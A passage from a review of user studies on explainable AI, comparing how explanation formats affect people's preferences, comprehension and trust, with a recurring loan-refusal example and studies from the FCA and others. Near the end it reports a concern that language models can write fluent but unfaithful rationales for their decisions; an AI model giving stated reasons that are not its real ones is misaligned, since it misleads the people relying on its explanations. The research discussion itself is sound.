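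That seems to contradict Ramon and colleagues, whose participants disliked counterfactuals after favorable decisions. The results may differ because Maruf and colleagues offered statements about possible changes after a basic explanation, while Ramon and colleagues made people choose between a counterfactual and a list of reasons. People who already know why a decision went their way may be curious about what could change it, even if they would choose the reasons when they can have only one.

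#### Applicants, staff and specialists

People's goals also depend on their jobs. In *Designing effective explainable AI*, Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026) worked with six people who use automated assessments at work, three in business lending and three in car insurance fraud detection. These six participants ranked several designs for each of four formats: feature importance, counterfactuals, rules and similar cases. Compliance officers, consultants, developers and other specialists then judged the designs in a workshop.

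The six users tended to prefer concise visual designs, such as a small set of rules or a plot of a case's risk beside that of similar cases, while the specialists often favoured more complete and technical ones. This difference is plausible, since somebody who handles many applications a day needs a quick answer, and a compliance officer may have to defend the system to a regulator. But six people are too few to establish a general preference, and they disagreed among themselves. One lender ranked a feature-importance design first, and another ranked it fourth. All three lenders ranked the same counterfactual design last, but one of the insurance staff ranked it third.

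Participants ranked designs only within each format, so the study can't show whether they preferred a counterfactual or a list of rules. It also included no applicants. Maathuis and colleagues point out that a bank employee often receives the explanation first and then has to pass it on to the customer. Seven experts scored what an explanation should achieve, from zero to two stars, and gave 1.8 to helping people understand how to change a decision and 1.3 to being compact.

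## Do people understand the system better with the format they prefer?

People can like an explanation and still misunderstand it, so several studies have asked the same participants both to rate explanations and to answer comprehension questions.

Forward prediction, in which people say what the system will do in a new case, is one of the more demanding tests of understanding. For example, suppose a neighbour of Nina's has missed one payment, owes €12,000 and earns €45,000. A reader who understands the bank's decision tree will answer its three questions with no, yes and yes, and predict an approval, while a reader who has learned only that large debts are bad will predict a refusal.

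### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, gave this kind of test to 231 people on Mechanical Turk. Their system was a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a policy, meaning a set of rules that says what to do in each situation, and this policy was a decision tree with three levels of tests. Each participant saw it in one of four formats:

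- a tree diagram
- basic text, which a template generated from the tree
- simplified text, with plainer wording and indentation
- a program, written as if-else statements

All four formats contained the same rules, which the car actually followed. This avoids a problem with many comparisons in earlier sections, where the formats also differed in content or came from different models.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. After receiving the explanation, they answered the same four questions again. Each time, they rated their confidence, which the researchers converted to a number between 0.2 ("not confident") and 1 ("extremely confident").

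The researchers combined predictions and confidence into one score:

score = sum of (confidence × result) after the explanation − sum of (confidence × result) before it

The result is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and each sum covers the four questions. Suppose someone predicts wrongly with a confidence of 0.6 before the explanation and correctly with a confidence of 0.8 after it. Their score for that question rises from −0.6 to +0.8, a gain of 1.4. With the same confidence levels, someone who was right both times gains 0.2, and someone who was wrong both times loses 0.2 because they became more confident in a wrong prediction.

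People who saw the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people who saw the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people who saw the basic text. On the combined score, people who saw the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people who saw the simplified text, and people who saw the program scored 1.4 points higher.

Participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, although it helped them less with the predictions. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats.

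Tambwekar and Gombolay's results only partly support their conclusion that people see text as more usable than trees. Only the simplified text scored significantly higher than the tree, and only on usefulness. For ease of use, the tree and the texts all scored higher than the program, with no significant difference reported between the tree and either text. The usefulness statements were also about the agent as a whole, such as "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance", so a participant could predict well with the tree and still not want such an agent.

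The ratings also depended on how the opening video ended, which had nothing to do with the explanation. Some participants saw the car reach a finish line, and others saw it crash. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the agent, but their prediction scores were no lower.

Simplifying the basic text didn't visibly help people predict what the system would do. The simplified version trailed the tree by slightly more than the original did. The tree may have done better because readers can ignore most of the policy. A complete three-level tree has seven tests, but any one situation involves only three of them. In a paragraph, readers have to find the sentences that apply. A program has the same branching layout as a tree, which could explain why it beat the simplified text on the combined score despite its poor ratings. The experiment did not test this idea directly.

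#### Programming experience

The more computer science experience participants had, the worse the simplified text did on the combined score relative to the tree and the program, and the less they liked the texts relative to the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and Tambwekar and Gombolay report that it often confused and discouraged people who could not code.

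People with little computer science experience almost certainly did not make more correct predictions with the simplified text than with the tree, although the paper's description of this result could suggest that they did. The tree's overall lead was 1.3 correct predictions, and only 46 of the 231 participants had any computer science experience. If the tree had given everyone else no advantage, its average lead among those 46 would have had to exceed six correct predictions, but there were only four questions. The tree's lead was probably smaller among novices than among experienced participants. How much smaller is uncertain, because each format had only about a dozen experienced users.

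The researchers also asked participants whether they learned better from pictures or from words. The answers predicted neither their ratings nor their scores. One participant, who described themselves as "better with visual learning", ignored the text explanation they received and relied on the video. But this study gives companies no reason to expect that customers would understand more if they chose a format based on how they think they learn best.

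### A language model's reasoning as a graph

Language models often justify an answer with a long written argument. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge such an argument better as text or as a graph. The graph put each premise and conclusion in a box, with coloured lines showing which statements supported or contradicted others. Readers could collapse branches and point at a box to see its full wording. The text version presented the same statements under headings and bullet points.

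In the experiment, 204 participants each used one format to solve 15 puzzles. Some people got verbal puzzles, such as using a list of someone's movements to work out when that person could have gone to the park. Others got visual puzzles, which required finding the pattern in a grid of shapes. Participants gave an answer, saw the model's argument and then gave a final answer. In five of the puzzles, the argument supported a wrong answer.

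| Effect of the graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong argument | −14 percentage points | not significant |
| Corrected a wrong argument | +13 percentage points | −23 percentage points |
| Rejected a right argument | not significant | +19 percentage points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Usability rating | −0.72 | not significant |
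| Helpfulness rating | not significant | +0.68 |
| Task load rating (higher is more demanding) | +0.53 | +0.94 |

For both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that helped them less. Effort alone can't explain this, because people found the graph more demanding for both kinds but still liked it for the visual puzzles.

The graph may have received low ratings in the verbal puzzles partly because it made mistakes in the argument easier to see, and some people held those mistakes against the design. About 23% of the people who used it for verbal puzzles tied their confidence in the design to whether the AI reasoned correctly, compared with 6% for visual puzzles. One participant wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." Springer and Whittaker's coloured words put off satisfied users in a similar way. A low rating is a poor reason to drop an explanation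 if people rated it low because it exposed real faults.

In the visual puzzles, the graph described shapes and patterns in boxes separate from the picture, so readers had to keep the grid in mind while they followed the argument. They still spent less time on each puzzle than people who read the text (28 seconds versus 37). Wang and colleagues suspect that the tidy structure made them feel they had understood, so they checked less. Participants asked for highlighting on the pictures themselves, similar to the display that medical students rated joint highest for brain scans.

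The benefit for verbal puzzles appeared only on hard questions, where the graph raised the share of corrected errors by 18 percentage points. But just one easy puzzle came with a wrong argument, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors in easy cases. The graph also seemed to help mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire. For the others, the format made no reliable difference on verbal puzzles.

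This is a different test from forward prediction. Participants had to judge whether an argument held up, and the graphs were built from arguments that a language model wrote for a given answer. Someone could find the flaw without learning anything about how the model usually reaches its answers. Participants also rated their own understanding, but the researchers do not list this among the significant differences, so the conflict is between performance and how satisfying or usable people found the format.

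Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study of recommender systems by Delarue and colleagues. Participants found graphs more usable and intuitive than feature-importance explanations, but text sometimes led to better measured understanding.

### Learning from an explanation

Participants in the driving study had the whole policy when they made their second set of predictions. Nina's letter explains only one refusal, and she might have to use it months later. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can learn how a system works from explanations of single decisions.

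In one study, 45 people without diabetes imagined being a patient whose system advises a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. Each situation listed three facts, such as the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep. One group received rules that stated the threshold behind the advice. A second group received two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the opposite advice had been correct. A third group received only the advice. After 18 practice cases, all participants saw 30 new situations without explanations, and had to predict the advice and pick the fact that would decide it.

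People who had seen rules were significantly better at picking the deciding fact than either of the other groups, and they felt they understood the system better than the group without explanations did. They were not significantly better at predicting the advice. The examples had no significant effect on any of the three measures.

People can name the deciding fact and still get the advice wrong, perhaps because they forget the exact limit. Nina might remember that her bank cares about debts but not whether the limit is €8,000 or €10,000. Participants said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule existed. The task may also have left too little to learn, since even people without explanations picked the deciding fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

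Across all 45 participants, felt understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.01) and a weak, non-significant correlation with picking the deciding fact (0.19). A study this size could have missed a modest relationship but should have detected a strong one. The rule group as a whole was right to feel that it had learned something, but the participants who felt surest had not learned noticeably more than the others.

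A second experiment with 45 other people used a system that was wrong a third of the time. Both rules and examples made people follow its advice more often, including when it was wrong, without significantly improving their decisions.

#### Letting people try things out

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested explanations of an algorithm with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. The algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. In the interactive explanations, people could change an applicant's test scores or grades and see whether the decision changed, while in the static ones they could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half of each kind also included a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw a list of the attributes the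 algorithm considered.

The participants then answered 12 questions. In some, they had to predict a decision or say which change would help an applicant most. Almost anyone would guess that better grades help, even without understanding the algorithm. To keep participants from relying on common sense, the researchers hid the names of three attributes and asked what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" went up.

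The values below are calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| What people used | Correct answers (of 12) | Reported understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, with workings | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Interactive, without workings | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Static, with workings | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Static, without workings | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

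Interactive explanations raised both measured and reported understanding, but they took several minutes longer to use. Some of the higher scores may reflect access to a useful tool rather than better understanding. Cheng and colleagues describe people using the interfaces to answer the questions, and someone who can type in an applicant's details can see the decision without working it out. Still, a borrower with such a tool could look up the answer too, which may be all the borrower wants.

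Showing the workings added about one correct answer but had no significant effect on reported understanding. The researchers suggest that the bar chart revealed how complicated the algorithm was, so people felt less sure of themselves even as they learned more. This is plausible and resembles what happened with the verbal graphs. But the five conditions in the table come in the same order on both measures, although some of the differences in reported understanding are tiny. The table therefore doesn't show people preferring one interface and learning more from another.

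Participants' reported understanding and their scores differed more clearly between people than between interfaces. Participants who were more familiar with technology reported understanding the algorithm better but did not score significantly higher. Those with a bachelor's degree scored about one point higher but did not report significantly better understanding. None of the interfaces changed trust. Several participants said they were uneasy about a machine making admissions decisions at all, and explaining its calculations more clearly doesn't address that concern.

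### What an explanation leaves out

In *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) showed 39 people a neural network's refusal of credit, based on the German Credit Data. One group saw a feature-importance table, and the other saw the same information in sentences. The group that read sentences reported better understanding (4.35 out of 5, against 3.63 for the table).

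Neither format did better on all the comprehension questions. Readers of the table were better at identifying which facts had counted in the applicant's favour (90% correct against 64%), probably because only the unfavourable facts had a minus sign in the table, while the favourable ones came last in the sentences. Readers of the sentences were better at recognising that the decision had not been close, probably because the sentences stated that the influences had been 81% for refusal and 19% for approval, which readers of the table would have had to work out. With 16 people in one group, 23 in the other and a single decision, the study can't settle which format is better, but a test with only one of those questions would have clearly favoured one format.

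People also need to notice what an explanation leaves out. Nina's counterfactual is that the bank would have approved her loan if she had owed €8,000. Her income counted against her almost as much as her debts, and a salary of €41,000 would also have been enough. The counterfactual is true but omits her income, so she might conclude that her debts mattered most and that her income was fine.

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this kind of over-reading with 200 people in the United Kingdom. The participants saw explanations of a model that predicts whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model was either a decision tree or a logistic regression, a formula that weights the inputs and turns the total into a probability. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and person:

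- a chart of feature importance for the model as a whole
- a map of how the prediction changes as two of the inputs vary
- a counterfactual sentence
- the model itself, as a tree diagram or a formula

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false, but didn't give enough information to judge the other, even though it sounded relevant. For example, a chart may show that body mass index and insulin strongly affect the model's predictions without showing whether higher values raise the predicted risk.

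| Explanation | Correct on what it stated | Correct on what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from the paper's regression estimates.)

Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so most of the figures in the last column are worse than chance. People tended to read an answer into the explanation even though it contained none. Some who saw the map assumed the two inputs on it were the most important. Others assumed the first test in a decision tree was the most important. At Nina's bank, the first test is about missed payments, and Nina passed it.

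Participants found the map and the feature-importance chart easier to understand than the counterfactual and the model itself. Those two displays also produced the most correct answers about what the explanations stated. Xuan and colleagues argue that the same two displays were the most misleading, and that people therefore understand an explanation better when it feels easy but are also more likely to infer more than it supports.

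The evidence for the second half of that argument is weaker. People were significantly better at spotting what an explanation left out only with the counterfactual. With the two popular displays, they did not do significantly worse than with the model itself, which they found hard to understand. Participants who did well on the stated information were also no worse at spotting what was missing. The statements had to differ between explanations, so some may have been harder to judge. A safer conclusion is that people read too much into nearly every explanation, and that finding one easy to understand does not prevent this.

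More confident people did not understand the explanations better. With two of the explanations, feature importance and the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who realised that they couldn't draw one.

Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing explanations so that each supplies information the other lacks. Nina's bank could add the feature-importance list to her counterfactual to show her how much her income had counted. The experiment did not test such pairs, and a longer letter gives people more to misread.

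### When do ratings and test results agree?

Clear reversals, in which people prefer one format and do better with another, are less common than the papers' summaries suggest. The driving study found a reversal between the simplified text and the tree, and the Graphionale experiment found one for each kind of puzzle. In the insulin and admissions studies, a format improved one measure without significantly changing another, which in small samples is weak evidence that the two measures conflict.

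People's impressions of a format are most likely to match their test results when the explanation directly shows what they are tested on. People found the map of two inputs easy and could read the answer off it. The insulin rules stated the deciding fact, and people who saw them felt they understood more and picked out that fact more often. Interactive tools may fit this pattern too, because they let people produce the answer on the spot.

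Ratings are a less reliable guide to understanding when people have to use the explanation, such as to apply a policy to a new situation, find a fault in an argument or notice a gap. For these tasks, a graph that exposes errors can be more useful than a smooth paragraph, even if it is less pleasant to read. Someone who reads too much into a chart may not feel confused, so asking whether the chart was clear won't reveal the mistake.

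How much weight a bank should put on ratings depends on what it wants Nina to learn from the letter. If it only wants her to know that her debts and income led to the refusal, a format that people find clear will probably do. If it wants her to work out whether paying off part of her debt would change the result, it should ask test readers that question. Ratings from the same readers could still show whether they would read the letter.

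Even if a format gets good average results on both measures, an individual's rating of their own understanding may be wrong. In the insulin study, people's sense of understanding was almost unrelated to how well they predicted the advice. In the admissions study, people more familiar with technology felt they understood more but did not score higher. If Nina ticks "I understand this decision", the bank learns something about her impression of the letter, but it would have to ask her another question to find out whether she knows what to change.

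## Do trust and confidence ratings track good judgement?

An explanation should also help people notice when a decision is wrong. Suppose Nina's bank had recorded somebody else's loan as hers, or had ignored €50,000 in savings. She could challenge either mistake only if she spotted it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested which explanations help people spot such mistakes.

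### Five credit decisions, three of them wrong

The researchers recruited 8,860 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine being five credit applicants in turn. For each one, participants saw the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, and accepted or challenged the decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for every correct answer.

The algorithm was a decision tree. The researchers had built it from real credit files to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment within 12 months. It correctly accepted one applicant and correctly rejected another, but it wrongly rejected the other three:

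- Wrong data: the algorithm's records showed a debt collection account that the applicant had never had.
- Too much weight on one fact: the algorithm looked only at recent debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000.
- A relevant fact left out: the algorithm took no account of an income of £280,000.

Participants could find the first mistake by comparing the explanation with the applicant's details. For the other two, they had to decide for themselves that the algorithm's reasoning was poor.

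Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, all presented as tables in plain language. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the facts the algorithm had considered, with the importance of each and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third added sources and averages to the second list. The fourth added the decision rule to the third, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

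The first column of figures below gives the results for the baseline, the available-data group. The other columns show how many percentage points higher or lower each group scored. Every difference of two points or more is statistically significant.

| Share of answers or participants | Available data | Feature importance | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly (average) | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
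| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant fact left out | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew the algorithm's role | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Knew which fact mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

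People who saw only the available data were best at judging the decisions, but they were the least confident and the least likely to think they had enough information. More than 90% of every group called the information helpful, so the FCA would have learned almost nothing from that rating about which explanation to use.

Three of the four rejections were wrong, so someone who challenged all four would have scored 80%. But the available-data group wasn't simply more suspicious, since 94% of them accepted the one correct rejection, about the same share as in the other groups. With only one correct rejection, the experiment provides little evidence about how often people would challenge sound decisions in general.

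Better understanding of the algorithm didn't prevent the mistakes either. The groups that saw feature importance were far better at naming the fact that mattered most, but many people in them then accepted a decision that relied too heavily on that fact.

### Why would a fuller explanation hide a mistake?

Belton and colleagues speculate, as one of two hypotheses, that extra information makes a mistake harder to find because there is more to search. The available-data explanation listed the most facts, and people who saw it were slightly worse at spotting wrong data. But if the algorithm had considered more facts, the other explanations would have been longer and might have lost this small advantage.

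The other hypothesis is that people check whether the algorithm followed its rule and forget to ask whether the rule is sound. Nina can confirm that she owes more than €10,000 and earns less than €40,000, so the refusal seems justified to her, even though her savings are not part of the rule. This would also explain the higher confidence, because checking whether a rule was followed gives a clear answer.

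The results of adding the decision rule to the combined explanation support the second hypothesis. Correct challenges fell from 71% to 59% when the algorithm had relied too much on one fact, and from 36% to 31% when it had left out a relevant fact, but only from 95% to 93% when the data was wrong. If length were the main problem, wrong data should also have become noticeably harder to spot, although that mistake was so obvious that people may have caught it even in a longer text.

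The comparison with the baseline is harder to interpret, because the other three explanations added feature importance but also dropped the facts that the algorithm had ignored. In the last case, the available-data table put the applicant's £280,000 income next to the average for past applicants, where it must have stood out. The other groups could see the income in the applicant's details, but their explanation didn't draw attention to it. Part of the baseline group's success may therefore come from this hint. The two combined explanations differed only in the rule, so the finding that the rule did harm is more secure.

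It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a mistake. The researchers called a decision wrong when it did not match their predictions of missed payments, but they acknowledge that real lenders set their own criteria. A participant who accepted a harsh rule may have noticed it was harsh but thought the lender was entitled to set it.

Belton and colleagues state further limits. They tested a simplified algorithm, one financial product and a handful of scenarios, and they did not design the experiment to establish why the explanations had different effects. They also presented everything in tables, although lenders often show feature importance as a chart.

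The experiment also had no control group that saw no explanation, because the researchers thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge a decision without information about how the lender had made it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the available-data table helped people or only did less harm than the other explanations. About half the participants who saw the table still accepted the decision that ignored a £280,000 income, so it would be useful to know how well people judge the decision from the applicant's details alone.

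### Visible models and missed mistakes

Belton and colleagues name *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) as the earlier project closest to theirs. It reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, but both versions gave the same prediction for nearly every flat in the experiments.

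The two-fact model added $1,000 for every square foot and $350,000 for every bathroom, which worked reasonably well for ordinary flats. The researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so a sensible person would lower the model's price.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary flats, where everyone would have done better to copy it. People who saw the weights of either version of the model also corrected its three-bathroom price less than people who didn't. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same results. As in the FCA study, people understood the model better but were worse at catching its mistake.

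The evidence on confidence is weaker than the FCA's. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple model's weights were slightly more confident that its predictions were right (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale) than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. Both groups followed their model equally closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

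The other two experiments help to explain the missed mistakes. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, then revised their estimates. Seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes on the odd flats. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

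Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that a screen full of numbers can distract people from the case they are judging. They think anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind, may have contributed in the first two experiments, where participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. People who could see the model's weights correctly guessed that its prediction would be high, and they kept their own prices near that figure. The others guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and their low guesses accidentally improved their final estimates.

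The FCA also warned its participants, but only in general terms, that the algorithm could make errors. A warning about the particular case may work better because it directs attention to something people can judge. It is also harder to provide. The researchers knew which flats were odd because they had chosen them, whereas a bank would need a way to detect unusual applicants, perhaps with a second model. Asking a loan officer for an opinion before showing the algorithm's recommendation would be simpler, though neither project tested that for lending.

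### What an average trust rating hides

Good judgement about an algorithm requires calibrated trust. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) describes how people accept a system's errors when they trust it too much and reject useful help when they trust it too little.

A higher average trust rating doesn't show that trust is better calibrated. Imagine a loan officer who rates trust in ten recommendations from 1 to 7. Eight of the recommendations are right and two are wrong, and the officer would respond to three explanation formats like this:

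| Format | Trust in the eight right ones | Trust in the two wrong ones | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Chart | 6 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Decision tree | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The average is 0.8 × trust when right + 0.2 × trust when wrong. A survey that reports only this figure would rank the sentence first and find no difference between the chart and the tree. But the chart is the only format that helps the officer tell good recommendations from bad ones. Its average is a full point below the sentence's because it exposed the two mistakes. When a system is usually right, trust in its wrong recommendations has little weight in the average, and a format that reveals mistakes scores lower because it reduces that trust.

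The FCA's results allow a similar calculation using behaviour instead of ratings, since accepting a decision is a way of trusting it. The acceptance rates below are averages of the published figures for the two correct and three wrong decisions.

| Explanation | Accepted correct decisions | Accepted wrong decisions | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available data | 95% | 27% | 72% |
| Feature importance | 96% | 32% | 78% |
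| Combination | 95% | 33% | 76% |
| Combination and rule | 95% | 39% | 76% |

Acceptance of correct decisions hardly changed, so nearly all the additional trust was in incorrect ones. These are group averages, so they don't show that the most confident people judged worst.

In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis and found that people tended to trust more explainable systems more. The correlation was statistically significant but moderate, and they concluded that explainability is not the main influence on trust. Because the meta-analysis covers only how much people trust a system, it doesn't show whether that trust tracks good judgement.

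This result is about how much people trusted a system, so a format like the sentence in the invented example would count as a success, even though the correlation can't show whether the trust was deserved.

### Can people trust a system they don't understand?

*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of explaining an AI system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Two highlighted the areas that mattered for the diagnosis, one using LIME and the other layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The third was a counterfactual image, a version of the X-ray altered to make the AI reach the opposite diagnosis. The 118 participants, few of whom had any experience in healthcare, tried to predict the AI's diagnosis for 12 X-rays and then rated their trust in the AI.

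People who saw counterfactual images predicted the AI's diagnoses far better than people who saw LIME's highlighting, by about one and a half standard deviations. Pneumonia shows up as cloudy patches, and the counterfactual images made the lungs cloudier or clearer. LIME only highlighted the areas that influenced the AI, and some participants concluded that it was focusing on the spine or the abdomen. Yet trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, and Mertes and colleagues remark that the LIME group's trust "might not be justified".

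That result is less certain than it sounds, because the published statistics for the comparison are inconsistent. The paper reports a t-value of −0.29 and a p-value of 0.07, but a t-value that small should have a p-value close to 0.8. If the t-value is correct, the groups trusted the AI almost equally. If the p-value is correct, the LIME group may well have trusted the AI less, and the study was too small to confirm it. The LRP group, which understood the AI about as poorly as the LIME group, trusted it significantly less than the counterfactual group.

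The counterfactual group's trust is also hard to call sensible, because participants seem to have had little basis for knowing how far to trust the AI. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was wrong on half of them. After each one, participants learned what the AI had decided, but apparently not whether the patient had pneumonia.

Confidence tracked good judgement better in this experiment. Participants rated their confidence in each prediction, and the counterfactual group was more confident only about the predictions it got right. The FCA asked for one general confidence rating after participants had judged all five decisions. People may be better at telling which of their answers are right than at rating their overall ability. Feedback may also have helped, because participants in the X-ray experiment learned after each image whether they had predicted the AI correctly.

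### Truthful and persuasive explanations

If trust ratings tracked the faithfulness of explanations, people would trust a system less when its explanations had nothing to do with its reasoning. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested this in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, using three classifiers that label tweets as offensive or harmless, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%.

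Each classifier came with truthful explanations, nonsensical ones or none. The truthful explanations highlighted four words that had driven the decision, and the nonsensical ones highlighted four words at random. To check that the difference was real, the researchers gave each classifier only the highlighted words and recorded how often it repeated its original decision. It did so at least 97% of the time with words from the truthful explanations and between 72% and 77% of the time with the random words.

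The 286 participants in the analysis first labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again with a classifier's help. Afterwards, they filled in a 19-statement trust questionnaire. The average scores come from Papenmeier's master's thesis, *Trust in automated decision making* (2019), which contains the full results of the experiment.

| Classifier's accuracy | Truthful explanation | Random words | No explanation |
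|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| 3% | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

When people saw no explanation, their trust closely followed the classifier's accuracy. That is encouraging, but they could see how often the classifier was right because people can judge for themselves whether a tweet is offensive. Someone in Nina's position can't check a credit score that way.

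Trust was a poor guide to how faithful an explanation was. People noticed something wrong with the random words when the classifier was right 76% of the time, perhaps because its three or four mistakes among the 15 tweets made them look more critically at the highlighting. With the best classifier, they trusted random words exactly as much as truthful ones. A trust questionnaire may therefore be a poor way for a bank to test its letters, because customers may be less likely to notice that the stated reasons are false when the bank's system is more accurate.

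#### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a false reason that sounds sensible, unlike random highlighting, which often looks silly. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with models that answer questions about pictures. Participants had to decide whether an answer was right without seeing the picture, as a blind user might. In one example, a model answers that an afternoon photo shows noon. Its explanation mentions a clock on a building, without giving the time on it, and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The detail about the shadows is wrong.

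Existing methods that score only the text gave this explanation between 0.88 and 1.00 out of 1. He and colleagues therefore devised two other scores. For the first, one model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture, and a second model looks at the picture and answers them. The score is the share of details it confirms, in this case 0.50. The second score measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. The text supported noon at 0.98, afternoon at 0.72 and morning at 0.01, with almost nothing for dawn, so the score was

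0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) ≈ 0.57.

The researchers multiplied the two scores and showed participants the result beside the explanation. This raised people's accuracy in judging the answers by 11.1 percentage points and lowered their rate of believing wrong answers by 15.4 points. So independent evidence about an explanation's quality can make people better calibrated, even if the explanation itself is no more convincing.

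The scores have their own weaknesses. On a set of photos taken by blind and low-vision people, the combined score did not distinguish the right answers of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from its wrong ones. The scores also don't measure faithfulness in the sense used here, because an explanation can describe a picture accurately without giving the model's real reason for its answer.

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a small language model to decide mortgage applications and explain its decisions. Consumers preferred its explanations to those of a baseline model for qualities including clarity, fairness and trustworthiness. One stage of the training rewarded readable and polite wording without changing the decision rule. If that stage contributed to the higher ratings, part of the gain in trust came from tone.

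The researchers warn of "fluent but unfaithful rationales". Their model must write its explanation before giving its decision, and training rewards the whole sequence when the decision is correct. This ties the explanation to the decision more closely than adding it afterwards would. It still doesn't prove that the stated reasons were the real ones, because the model can be rewarded for a correct decision that it reached for other reasons. A more direct test, which consumers rating the letter's trustworthiness can't run, would be to change a fact that the letter cites, such as the applicant's debts, and see whether the decision changes.

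### Do trust ratings at least predict use?

Companies can reasonably reply that a sound system is no use if customers and staff refuse to work with it. Trust ratings would therefore be worth collecting if they predicted willingness to use a system, even if they did not measure its quality.

Rehman's survey appears to support the reply. In May and June 2026, 342 people in South Korea each answered questions about an AI system they used. People who trusted their system more were more likely to say they could judge when to trust it (a standardised coefficient of 0.631). People who said this also reported relying on the system more (0.600). Multiplying the two coefficients gives 0.38, so in Rehman's model, when trust is one standard deviation higher, reported reliance is 0.38 standard deviations higher through people's belief that they can judge when to trust the system.

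But the survey measured reliance with another rating. The same people answered all the questions at the same time about a system they had chosen themselves, and people who like a product tend to agree with every favourable statement about it. Rehman says the survey shows associations between perceptions and doesn't establish that anyone's trust or reliance was appropriate. The link between trust and self-assessed calibration is also limited evidence of good judgement, since a person who trusts a system far too much would probably also claim to know when to trust it.

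The reply does worse when researchers observe what people do. In Papenmeier's thesis, this is how people responded to the most accurate classifier:

| Explanation | Reported trust | Changed a wrong label to the classifier's right one | Changed a right label to the classifier's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 2.68 | 30% of chances | 4 of 14 people |
| Random words | 2.68 | 21% of chances | 2 of 17 people |
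| None | 3.00 | 32% of chances | 1 of 23 people |

(The last column counts only people who saw the classifier make a mistake.)

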